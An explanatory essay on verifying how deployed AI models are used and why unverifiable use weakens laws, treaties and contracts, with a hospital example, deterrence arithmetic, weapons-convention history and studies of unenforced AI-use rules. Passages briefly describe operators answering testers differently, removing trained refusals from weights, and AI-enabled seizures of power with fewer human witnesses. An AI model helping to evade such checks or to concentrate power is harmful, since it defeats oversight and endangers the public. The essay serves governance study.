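# Verifying how AI is used, and why unverifiable use weakens outside limits on it

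## What it means to verify how an AI system is used

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, verification means checking whether a stated claim or rule about an AI system holds, using evidence that the checked party cannot simply make up. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) defines it as confirming whether actors comply with rules they have agreed to. The paper draws a comparison with the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. Verification is also familiar outside AI, and *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) mentions both parents who check that a child has brushed its teeth and states that check on a nuclear-armed rival.

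A claim about AI may concern how a developer trained a model, how many chips a company owns, or how somebody uses the finished model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* includes the last kind, which it calls uses at inference time. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. Research on checking any of these claims is young. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found only a handful of papers from 2023 to 2025 explicitly about verifying the most advanced AI, and the experiments in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used one very small model on one chip.

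### Verification and evaluation

Evaluation means measuring what a model can do or how it behaves in tests. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) distinguishes it from verification with an example about training data. Someone doing an assessment (the paper's term for evaluation in a broad sense) might try to find out what data a model was trained on, while a verifier has to confirm or refute a claim that the developer trained the model on a specific dataset.

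Tests of a model don't show whether people are following a rule about how to use it. Suppose a hospital promises to use a model only for booking appointments, and tests show that the model answers medical questions accurately and refuses to help with weapons. If the hospital then has the model decide which patients get a bed, it has broken its promise, even though the test results are still correct.

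Baker and colleagues point out that testing a company's public product also reveals nothing about deployments that are not public, such as a disinformation operation running on the same model. A dishonest operator might also recognise the tester's requests and answer them differently. Still, verification often needs evaluation as one of its steps, because once a verifier knows which model ran, somebody has to test whether it has the properties the rule requires. Evaluation depends on verification too, since even perfect tests don't help with a model the verifier doesn't know about.

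### The parties and the limits on them

Suppose the hospital promises, "We use model M only to schedule appointments." The developer is the company that trained M, producing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model. The provider runs M for others. The deployer, here the hospital, uses M for a purpose, and the users are the receptionists who type requests into it. The verifier checks the hospital's claim, and may be the provider, an auditor, a health regulator or, under a treaty, a rival state. Baker and colleagues use "Prover", a term from computer security, for the party trying to show that it complies, here the hospital, which may not actually comply.

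One organization can hold several of these roles. The company that trained M may also host it, and a hospital that obtains the weights and runs them on its own machines is its own provider. More companies may also be involved. If the hospital buys booking software that a firm built on M, then, as Reuel and colleagues note, it is unclear how the developer and the firm should divide the duty to give outsiders access to usage records, and those records may reveal how the firm's product works.

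An external constraint is a limit on AI use that comes from outside the user, such as a law, a treaty, a contract or a provider's usage policy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites European Union legislation from 2024 and Chinese rules from 2023 as examples of binding regulations on generative AI, which cover acceptable uses, transparency or testing.

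The best-known treaty of this type is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons agree not to make or acquire them, and under Article III they accept IAEA safeguards to verify that they comply (IAEA safeguards glossary, 2022). They may still use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, so the treaty restricts one use of the technology rather than the technology itself. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has no verification protocol (Harack, Trager et al., *Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025).

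Private parties set limits on use through contracts and usage policies. Some developers publish a model under a licence that reserves the right to take legal action against anyone who breaks its terms. A usage policy is a provider's rules for its customers. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) observe in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* that an owner who offers a model only through an interface, without handing over the weights, can enforce rules on its use and withdraw access.

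A built-in constraint is a limit that the developer trains into the model, such as refusing certain requests. It works without anyone watching, which is an advantage over the other kinds. But a refusal can depend only on what reaches the model, so a request to put forty patients in order looks much the same whether the hospital is filling a clinic's calendar or rationing beds. Somebody who holds the weights may also be able to train the refusals away. Baker and colleagues list this among the things that a model's behaviour alone may not reveal. If a model helps with something harmful, an outsider may not know whether its safeguards were always weak or somebody removed them.

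### Five claims in one sentence

The hospital's sentence is short, but a verifier has to take it apart, because any one of the following claims can fail while the rest hold:

1. Only the hospital's own staff use the booking system.
2. The model that answers them is M, in the version the hospital named.
3. The work that M does there is scheduling.
4. M can reach the appointment calendar and nothing else, and has no authority beyond making bookings.
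5. The hospital does not use M for anything else, anywhere.

Evidence about who is using M comes from account records and log-ins. These link a request to an account, but only loosely to a person, since staff can share a password and another research group can borrow an access key. Reuel and colleagues also warn that customers of computing companies may split their work across several accounts to hide what they are doing.

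Which model runs is a separate question, and the hospital itself may not know the answer. Bluemke and colleagues describe someone who receives a model's predictions and wants to know whether they come from the version that auditors approved. Anyone who stores or passes on information can alter it first, and the recipient can't tell. The model can also change for innocent reasons. Providers often update their hosted models, sometimes without notice, so a hospital that tested M in January may be using a different model by June. One possible kind of evidence is attestation, a signed statement from hardware or software about what code or model it is running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes receipts for inference that could show, among other things, that a deployed model has passed the required evaluations.

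Purpose is harder to verify, because it depends partly on what somebody intends. Harack and colleagues leave agreements solely about intent out of their analysis because a statement of intent is not a verifiable claim; a verifier can only check things that leave observable traces. A limit such as "for scheduling" therefore has to be restated as something observable, for example that every request contains a patient's name, a clinic and some dates, and every answer is a time slot. Suppose M reads the referral letters and, because of the symptoms described, gives one patient tomorrow morning and another a date six weeks away. Each record still has the form of a booking, but the hospital may have handed M a medical decision. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists checks on whether a system served a particular industry, such as healthcare, but that is a much coarser question than whether M only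 books patients or also ranks them by medical need.

How much harm a wrong answer can cause depends on M's tools and authority. M can double-book a surgeon if it has permission to write to the calendar, and it could order drugs if it were connected to the pharmacy system. A verifier would need a list of the systems M can reach, its permissions in each, and a record of the actions it took, since a log of the text alone may omit those actions. The verifier would also need to know whether a receptionist has to approve each booking. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says a receipt might confirm safeguards and automated oversight during deployment. However, Harack and colleagues call verification underexplored for models that act through external tools.

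### Correctness and completeness

Declared use is use that the deployer has reported to the verifier. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Checking the claims about users, model, purpose and tools tests whether the declaration is correct, and checking that the hospital does not use M in any other way tests whether it is complete.

The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from nuclear inspection. According to the IAEA (2013), its comprehensive agreements with states give it the right and the obligation to verify that their declarations are correct and complete, so that there is credible assurance that nobody is diverting declared nuclear material and that no undeclared nuclear activities exist. For a long time, the agency was much better equipped to verify correctness. It has written that the system it developed through the early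 1990s had limited capability to deal with completeness, a weakness that became clear when a clandestine weapons programme was discovered in Iraq.

The gap has since narrowed but not closed. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and more locations. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of these states. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. An unfinished evaluation is not evidence of cheating, but it shows that the question of completeness can stay open long after the declared material has been verified, even for an inspectorate with decades of practice and a legal right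 of entry.

Declared use is easier to verify than undeclared use because a declaration gives the verifier specific claims to check. If the hospital hands over a log of 400 requests from last Tuesday, an inspector can pick twenty and compare them with the calendar to see whether any are false. The log alone is not enough, since the UN Scientific Advisory Board states that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. But nobody has a list of the uses the hospital left out. The radiology department might have its own account, a manager might paste patients' letters into M from home, or a server in the basement might hold a copy of the weights. Accurate entries in the booking log are not evidence against any of these, and the value of a search that finds nothing depends on how thorough it was. Harack and colleagues describe the same asymmetry between states, where one demonstration can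 show that a capability exists, but credible evidence that it does not exist may have to come from many sources.

Baker and colleagues turn the two ideas into four checks. Applied to the hospital, these would catch a falsified log, an honest log that contains forbidden uses, other work on declared machines, and undeclared machines. If the chances of detection are *p*₁ to *p*₄, a hospital that wants to cheat and knows the odds will take the route where it is least likely to get caught, so the chance of catching it is about min(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄). For example, if an inspector would spot a falsified log nine times in ten but a hidden server only one time in ten, the chance of catching the hospital is about one in ten. This is an approximation, as Baker and colleagues say, and it ignores small violations spread over several routes.

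Verifiers can partly make up for the missing list by accounting for all the computing power available, so that little remains for undeclared work. This helps more with a national AI programme than with a hospital. Baker and colleagues limit their framework to activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for months, and they expect that small deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margins of error. Booking appointments takes a tiny fraction of that capacity, as would most undeclared uses a hospital might make of M.

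### Four places where the model may run

Where M runs largely determines how much of this evidence exists and who holds it. In a hosted service, the provider runs M on its own servers and the hospital sends it requests. The provider can know which account sent a request and which model answered it, and can usually see the text in both directions. It cannot see what the hospital does with the answer or what the hospital sends to other providers. A regulator or an injured patient sees only what the provider or the hospital hands over. Reuel and colleagues note that logs of these requests and answers may matter in court when somebody is harmed, but that opening them to outsiders raises serious privacy questions.

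In a private cloud, the hospital rents machines and runs M on them under its own control. The company that owns the machines typically collects high-level data about its customers and their workloads. Reuel and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can reliably infer from such data what kind of work is being done. Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic, calling reliable classification very difficult even with substantial data on hardware use and when nobody is trying to hide anything. The cloud company might know that the hospital rented two chips in March and kept them busy all month, but not whether the chips were being used to book appointments.

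An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks, so a supplier that delivers M into it cannot monitor how M is used afterwards. Armed forces use such networks for classified work. According to Harack and colleagues, outsiders can learn only a closed data centre's rough size, from satellite pictures, and perhaps the approximate type of hardware inside, which can serve many different purposes. More detailed information has to come from people who have been inside or from devices that the operator has agreed to install.

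When a model runs from downloaded weights, there may be no supplier monitoring its use. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and Bluemke and colleagues write that once a laboratory has released a model openly, it has "no way of verifying how it is being used". A licence may give the laboratory the right to sue over a breach, but the laboratory may never hear of the breach. It may not even know that the hospital has a copy, whereas the supplier of an air-gapped network knows who its customer is and can write conditions into the sale. Open weights also weaken the checks in the other settings, because a hospital whose hosted account contains only bookings could be running a second copy of the same model on a machine that nobody has asked about.

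## Why a rule that cannot be checked does not constrain

A hospital that has promised to use a model only for booking appointments, and that knows nobody can check, will keep the promise only for as long as it wants to. The case for verifying AI use starts from this observation. In its boldest version it ends with the claim that a capable AI system is unsafe to deploy anywhere that nobody can verify its use. The steps are:

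1. Whether it is safe to deploy a capable AI system depends on what people do with it, as well as on the model itself.
2. Some possible uses would do grave harm, and some deployers would gain from them.
3. Built-in constraints, such as trained refusals, do not reliably stop those uses.
4. Only external constraints are left to stop them: laws, treaties, contracts and providers' policies.
5. An external constraint holds back a deployer who wants to break it only if somebody is likely enough to find out, and early enough to respond.
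6. Where nobody can verify use, nobody is likely to find out.
7. Therefore, it is unsafe to deploy a capable AI system where nobody can verify its use.

This is the strong form of the argument, and it depends heavily on premise 4. The weak form replaces that premise with the more modest one that external constraint is one of several safeguards, along with trained refusals, the conscience of the deployer's staff and the defences of potential victims. The conclusion is then only that unverifiable use removes one safeguard. How much this matters depends on how well the others work. A hospital with strict professional ethics and alert patients might be safe enough without an inspector.

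The steps come from different writers, and some of the best support for premises 1 and 3 comes from two critics of the conclusion, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives another example of a request whose purpose is hidden from the model. A persuasive email to a company's employee could be either marketing or phishing (tricking somebody into giving up a password). They conclude that training models to refuse misuse is brittle and will probably stay so.

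Premise 5 is the usual reason for wanting verification. Reuel and colleagues, for example, write that governments may need to verify both that companies comply with regulations and that other countries comply with international rules. Premise 6 has some direct evidence. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not use public documents and ordinary access to the models to confirm that a provider was serving the model it had evaluated. More testing may not help. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that tests of behaviour are the wrong kind of evidence. But a provider can see much more on its own servers than an outsider can, so premise 6 is true for some verifiers and settings and false for others.

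### Safe for which use?

David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, defends a claim close to premise 1, that calling a model safe is meaningless until someone has specified what it is for. He compares models to metal rods. Engineers rate a rod for a certain load, duration and temperature range, and the same rod can pass for one application and fail for another. Language models have no such specification. Auditors and red teams (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) look for failures they already know about, without an agreed standard for any particular application. Manheim therefore calls a released model unsafe unless its developer has stated which uses it is safe for, verified that it meets a standard for those uses, and told people not to use it for anything else.

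Verifying how a model is used can reduce the danger itself as well as the uncertainty about it, because people react to checks. A hospital that expects an inspector on Tuesday may behave differently on Monday. This weakens one reply to Manheim, which is that he has shown that nobody is entitled to call the model safe, but not that it is dangerous. The reply compares the model to a rod that nobody has written a standard for. Fitting that rod in a car would be foolish, but the rod is as strong as it would be with a standard. The reasoning works well for rods but less well for rules on use, where checks can change behavior.

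*The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, applies a similar idea to deciding which uses of AI to permit. It proposes that institutions authorise specific uses, each with a named deployer who is responsible for it. It opposes banning AI from areas such as medicine or criminal justice until researchers can explain the model's inner workings.

One reason is that a model can be good at one task and bad at another that looks similar. The paper cites a field experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants access to AI. It improved their work on many tasks, but on one complex managerial task the consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to find a correct solution than those without it. A single certificate for the model would have been inaccurate for some of these tasks. The other reason is that societies already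 license experts whose thinking they can't inspect. Nobody needs to understand how a surgeon thinks before letting her operate, but she has to pass exams and can be sued or lose her licence.

Under this proposal, an authorised use needs a defined scope, an independent way to check outputs, monitoring after release, an accountable party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Each of these six components *v*ᵢ scores 1 if it is present and properly documented and 0 if it isn't. The overall result is min(*v*₁, …, *v*₆), so one zero blocks the deployment even if the other five score 1.

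This is close to the strong form of the argument, and the paper's survey shows how demanding its rule would be. The survey grades the rules in five fields (medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice) as high, medium or low on each component, and every field has at least one low. Medicine is graded low on monitoring. A review of 692 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved found that the documents for only 62 (9.0%) included a prospective study of performance after release. The paper accepts that its rule would block devices with no monitoring plan. If every low counted as a zero, the rule would block deployments in all five fields. These gaps may still be harmful, but the fact that regulators tolerate them is a reason to doubt that each one alone makes a deployment unsafe.

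Scope is also hard to measure without verification. *The Open-Box Fallacy* suggests using the share of logged queries that fall within the authorised use. If a hospital is authorised to use AI only for bookings, and 9,900 of its 10,000 logged queries are about bookings, it scores 99%. But if staff send 5,000 more queries, all forbidden, through an unlogged account, the true share is 66%.

### Deterrence

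Suppose a deployer cares only about gains and losses. Breaking a rule brings a gain *b*. With probability *p*, somebody catches the violation and imposes a penalty *F*, so the expected penalty is *p* × *F*. The deployer complies only if

*p* × *F* ≥ *b*.

In the standard model of deterrence, which the economist Gary Becker set out in a 1968 paper on crime, a penalty deters a violation only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught is at least as large as the gain from the violation. If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 100, the chance of being caught must be at least 10%. If the chance is only 1%, the penalty must be at least 1,000, and if the chance is zero, no penalty is large enough.

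*p* is the probability that somebody detects the violation, traces it to the deployer, proves it, and is willing to punish it. If each step succeeds half the time, given that the previous ones have, *p* is about 6%, which is too low in this example.

A legislator might try to make up for weak detection with harsher penalties, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and few institutions can punish a great power. There is also the risk of punishing the innocent. Let *f* be the chance that the authorities wrongly punish a deployer who complied. Complying now has an expected cost of *f* × *F*, so the condition becomes

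(*p* − *f*) × *F* ≥ *b*.

Suppose the penalty *F* is 100, a violator has a *p* = 10% chance of being penalized, and a compliant deployer has an *f* = 4% chance of being penalized by mistake. Cheating then raises the expected penalty by only 6, so a deployer who stands to gain 10 will cheat. If the evidence can't distinguish violators from anyone else, *p* equals *f*, and even an enormous penalty gives no one a reason to comply. A verifier therefore has to clear honest deployers as well as catch dishonest ones.

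### Restraint between rivals

Rivals may break a rule even when neither wants to cheat. In a simple example, two states would each prefer to hold back from some military use of AI, as long as the other does too. Each state gets 3 points if both hold back, 2 if it goes ahead alone, 1 if both go ahead, and 0 if it holds back alone. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* expects 3*q* points from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from going ahead, so holding back is better only if *q* is above one half.

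If holding back alone would be a disaster, worth −4 instead of 0, the state needs *q* to be above five-sixths. Both states still prefer mutual restraint, but each needs much more confidence in the other. If neither can check what the other is doing, each may go ahead first out of fear, and an honest state has no way to reassure its rival.

Companies face a similar problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, observes that companies bound by a rule want their rivals bound by it too, and that countries might refuse to restrict their own companies unless they can see rival countries doing the same. Baker and colleagues write that a state that restricts its companies first may weaken its own AI industry and still face the same hazards from other countries' systems.

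States sometimes restrain themselves without being able to check on a rival. In November 1969, President Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons programme, although no treaty allowed American inspectors into Soviet laboratories. A common explanation is that his advisers saw little military value in the weapons, so the United States had little to lose by giving them up alone. The Soviet government instead decided at about the same time to build a large new programme, as Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*.

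### Detection in time

A penalty deters only if someone will still be able to impose it. A group that uses AI to take over a government may also control the courts that would have tried it. The penalty *F* is then zero for a violator who succeeds, so detection helps only if it happens before the takeover is complete.

Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance each month of discovering a forbidden project. The chance that they find it before it is finished is about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶) if it takes six months, and 5% if it takes one. If the project's gain is 10 and the penalty for being caught before finishing is 100, the inspections deter the longer project but not the shorter one, even if the inspectors would eventually have discovered both.

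The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement calls for timely detection of diverted nuclear material, and the agency sets its deadlines according to how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. Its goal is about one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is nearly ready to use, and about a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work. An equivalent interval for AI is hard to identify, because an operator can switch a model from a permitted task to a forbidden one between two requests. A yearly inspection could reveal the switch afterward, but to stop it, someone would have to be watching at the time or control the model's access to the tools it needs.

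After most forbidden uses, the violator can still be punished. If the hospital secretly has its model rank patients by medical need, a regulator can fine the hospital a year later. That is too late for patients who waited too long, but the prospect of a fine can still deter the hospital. Early detection matters most for seizures of power and acts of war, because the violator may end up stronger than whoever was supposed to enforce the rule.

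### Fewer witnesses

Even when nobody inspects an organization, its staff can refuse an order or report it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could weaken this check. In the past, someone who wanted to seize power needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. If AI systems could do the work of these people, a leader would need far fewer of them, and the systems might be loyal to that leader alone.

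The number of people involved can greatly change the chance that a violation is reported. If each of *n* participants independently has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 63% for a staff of 1,000 and about 2% for 20 people directing AI systems. With the same gain of 10 and penalty of 100, the risk of a report would be a sufficient deterrent with the large staff but not with the small one.

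The calculation makes large staffs look like a stronger check than they are, because real employees don't decide independently. Fear or shared loyalty can keep all of them quiet at once. AI systems might provide some evidence to replace the missing witnesses, since software can record every instruction it receives. Developers could also train models to refuse illegal orders. But a record is useful only if somebody outside the organization can read it, and a leader who has the model's weights may be able to remove the refusals.

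### Two weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention is a test of the argument because it has no verification protocol. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, after 22 governments, including the Soviet one, had deposited their ratifications, according to the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*. By then the Soviet Union was already building the programme that Zilinskas describes, which began in about 1972 and used genetic engineering to create bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural ones. In September 1992, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, admitted at a news conference that the Soviet Union had been violating the convention. The Los Angeles Times (1992) quoted him as saying that the offensive work had gone on from 1946 until March 1992.

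Outsiders learned about the programme from people who had worked in it. According to a history from CISSM (2019), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, it was exposed mainly by a well-placed defector who reached Britain in 1989. President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher then confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who denied that any programme existed, and it took three more years to obtain an admission. Some Soviet officials knew that the denials were false. According to a book presentation, also from CISSM (2019), when Colonel Kanatjan Alibekov brought the deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov, the official reply to a British and American complaint of May 1990, Karpov told him that "none of what is written here is true".

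This history fits the deterrence argument, since the Soviet leadership could run the programme for about 17 years with little risk that anyone would prove it. It also shows that witnesses can expose a violation but may speak late or never. No one exposed the programme until a defector did in 1989, and according to Zilinskas, none of the military officers who ran it has ever spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

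Still, the lack of inspections probably did not cause the Soviet decision. Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971, before the convention opened for signature. He looks for its origins in geopolitical pressures, the way the Soviet Union chose its weapons, and the poor state of Soviet biology. Soviet biologists could get genetic engineering accepted by pointing to its military uses. Inspections might not have removed any of these motives, but they could have made the programme riskier to continue after 1975.

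Uncertainty about the programme also continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992, American officials told reporters they were convinced that President Yeltsin was sincere about complying. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that elements of the offensive programme continued in Russia, that high-level officials were again calling the Soviet work defensive, and that the military's biological institutes remained closed to outsiders. Even if Russia were complying fully today, it would have no agreed way to prove it. The convention's members are still negotiating about compliance and verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after the August 2026 session, only five negotiating days remained for a working group to complete its recommendations to a 2027 review conference.

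Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, members declare their stocks and production sites, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verify the declarations. In 2023, the OPCW confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, which held more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Undeclared weapons have been a harder problem. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared, but OPCW investigators concluded in 2020 that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks in 2017. Members can also demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

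The chemical treaty, which has inspectors, has confirmed disarmament in a way the biological convention never could, but inspection did not guarantee that declarations were complete or that governments would act on suspicions. Two treaties are a small sample, and they differ in other ways. Old chemical stockpiles filled whole depots, while a biological laboratory can be small and do much the same work whether it serves medicine or weapons. AI use is closer to biology in this respect, so adding inspectors to an AI treaty would not necessarily produce the same results as the chemical treaty.

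### Norms and liability

People often follow rules that nobody enforces. The Wikipedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* notes that no state today says it has or wants biological weapons, or claims that using them in war would be legitimate. Many members have probably complied for their own reasons. The deterrence inequality can accommodate them if it includes *m*, what a violation would cost the deployer in conscience or pride even if nobody found out:

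*p* × *F* + *m* ≥ *b*.

Premise 5 is about deployers who want to break the rule, for whom *m* is smaller than *b*. The Soviet Union, for example, respected the norm enough to lie about its programme, but continued it anyway. A deployer whose *m* is at least as large as *b* complies without any verification, but that would be a good objection only if the premise were about deployers in general. Fear for one's reputation doesn't belong in *m*, because a reputation suffers only when other people find out.

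Liability doesn't require anyone to monitor use, because the injured person brings the evidence. Liability works best when the harm is visible and easy to trace. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where people can usually link an accident to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still disagree about which harms the products have caused. Many uses of AI within organizations would be more like social media. Somebody will notice if a hospital's model double-books a surgeon, but a patient whose appointment is six weeks away doesn't know whether a model judged her symptoms less urgent than someone else's.

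Laws can give potential victims more information. In the United States, as *The Open-Box Fallacy* describes, a lender that rejects an applicant has to give specific reasons, which the applicant can then dispute. This gives the applicant a modest way to verify the decision. The public still can't see how the lender's model performs overall, or how often appeals change a decision.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that trained refusals are a weak defence. They conclude that the main defences should be where an attack would do its damage, not that somebody should monitor how people use models. Email filters and browser warnings stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Against biological attacks, they propose controls on obtaining materials, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. These defences also work when the attacker uses a model that nobody can monitor.

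Kapoor and Narayanan develop this into a case against nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI out of dangerous hands, in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Nuclear nonproliferation could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent because its core techniques are widely known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If governments rely on a single barrier, one breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train could break it. Enforcing the barrier would also require ever more control over companies and researchers who have harmed nobody.

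Kapoor and Narayanan use computer security as their precedent. Tools that search software for vulnerabilities have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet defenders used them to fix their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time teenagers could take major websites offline. They also concede that governments have underinvested in resilience, and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended.

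This objection is serious against the strong form of the argument, because premise 4 leaves out some safeguards, but it is less effective against the weak form. Kapoor and Narayanan mainly oppose restrictions on who may have a model, whereas verification can also apply to a deployer who is entitled to have one. In the earlier essay, they approve of regulators' emphasis on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it, and those regulators need some way to find out how it is used. Some of their own defences are also checks, since screening DNA orders means verifying what a customer is trying to buy.

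Resilience also depends on the victim having defences that the attacker doesn't control. A company can filter phishing emails from strangers, but a patient has no comparable defence if her own hospital lets a model ration beds. Citizens have few defences against a government that uses AI to watch them or to replace officials who would have disobeyed. The remaining safeguards are mostly courts, journalists and elections, which all depend on somebody finding out what the hospital or government did. *AI as Normal Technology* also expressly excludes military AI, so its case for resilience doesn't settle whether armed forces can safely use AI that outsiders can't check.

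### Harmless uses

Premise 2 concerns uses of AI that would do grave harm, so the argument doesn't require checking every use. Most people use AI for things like drafting letters and summarising meetings, and checking all of this would be very expensive and greatly reduce privacy, for little benefit. Where the possible harm is small, society can tolerate some violations. Authorising specific uses also lets the level of scrutiny vary. *The Open-Box Fallacy* would let the same model help with low-stakes drafting while prohibiting it from making diagnoses on its own.

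The account the hospital opened for drafting letters may give access to a model that could also rank its patients. A verifier could avoid reading every letter by checking that the drafting tool has no access to medical records or the appointment calendar, but a clerk could still paste in a list of patients and follow the ranking it gives.

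## What happened to rules on AI use that nobody could check

Journals, universities, conferences and government offices have made rules about AI use, often with no way to tell whether anyone follows them. In a few cases, researchers or auditors later compared the rule with what people did. The stakes in these cases were low, but they provide quantitative evidence.

### Journals that ask authors to disclose

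*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers the AI policies of 5,114 highly ranked scientific journals and the abstracts of about 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy. Nearly all of these (3,556) allowed authors to use AI but required them to disclose it. Only 27 banned it.

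He and Bu didn't try to decide which individual papers contained AI text. They estimated the share for large groups of papers, using the fact that language models favour certain adjectives. Let *H*(*w*) be how often the adjective *w* appears in human writing and *A*(*w*) how often it appears in AI writing. If a share *α* of a group's text comes from AI, the adjective should appear with frequency

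(1 − *α*) × *H*(*w*) + *α* × *A*(*w*).

Suppose an adjective makes up 1% of the adjectives in human abstracts and 11% of those in AI abstracts. If it makes up 3% of the adjectives in this month's abstracts, *α* is about 20%. The actual method uses all the adjectives at once and picks the *α* that makes the observed frequencies most likely.

The estimated share of AI text rose from 2023 onwards, and its monthly growth did not differ significantly between journals with and without a policy. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers from 2023 or later for statements that the authors had used AI for writing. They found 76, or about 0.1%. The disclosure rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but they estimate that even then only one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed statistical signs of it.

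The first result is weaker evidence that authors broke the rules than it looks. Almost none of the policies banned AI, so authors who polished a paper with ChatGPT were following the rules if they disclosed it, and there was no reason for use to grow more slowly at journals with a policy. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too new to have an effect.

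The disclosure rate is a better test because most of the policies required disclosure. Some of the missing disclosures have innocent explanations. The search included journals without a policy, and a few journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or submission form that readers never see. Authors may also not know the rule, or may fear that editors will think less of them for using AI. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) emphasises this fear. Still, there is little sign that the policies prompted the disclosures that were made. About two-thirds of the disclosing papers were in journals with a policy, roughly the same as the share of journals that have one. This comparison is crude because some journals publish far more papers than others.

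Disclosure seems to be more common where authors have to address it before they can submit. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) requires disclosure at submission. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that the association found probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted to its journals in 2024, and that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI. Compliance is still poor, but apparently much better than one in 40.

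Some rules on AI use are hard to check because they are unclear. Glynn (2024) gathered 768 published examples of apparently undeclared AI use and called on publishers to enforce their policies wherever they can detect a violation. In an interview with Bradford for *The Scientist*, he also criticised policies that exempt "light editing", because nobody has defined where light editing ends. Even with an author's entire conversation with the model, a verifier might not know whether the author had broken such a rule.

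### A signed promise that nobody screened

An American master's programme in public policy is a clearer test because it banned AI outright. Applicants had to sign a statement that they had received no prohibited help with their essays, and from 2023 the statement also covered generative AI. The admissions office didn't run the essays through a detector or systematically punish violations.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analysed 7,462 applications from 2020 to 2025 with GPTZero, a commercial program that classifies text as human or AI. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before applicants could use ChatGPT. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that it classified with high confidence as mainly AI-written. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic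 ones. These figures are probably underestimates, because the program is designed to avoid false accusations and so misses some AI text.

Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay still reduced an applicant's chance of admission by about 1.5 percentage points, after adjusting for hundreds of other characteristics. In an experiment, admissions staff given one AI essay and one human essay would correctly tell which was which about 70% of the time. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written. But applicants had no way of knowing about this informal penalty, so it couldn't deter them.

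The study shows that a signed promise did not stop most applicants from using AI. It doesn't show how many would have kept the promise if the office had screened essays, because no group of applicants faced the same ban with screening. Some may have broken the rule because they thought it unreasonable or didn't realise how much help it prohibited. The earlier ban on help from other people was just as hard to check, and nobody knows how many applicants had a friend rewrite their essays before 2022.

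### Reviewers who agreed not to use AI

When the AACR's journals banned the researchers who review submitted papers from using AI, the number of reviews with signs of AI text fell by half and then rose again, according to HighWire Press' *AI and Peer Review*. The initial drop suggests that some people obey a new rule without much enforcement, at least for a while. The later rise could mean that reviewers learned they were unlikely to be punished, but AI use was also growing everywhere else at the time.

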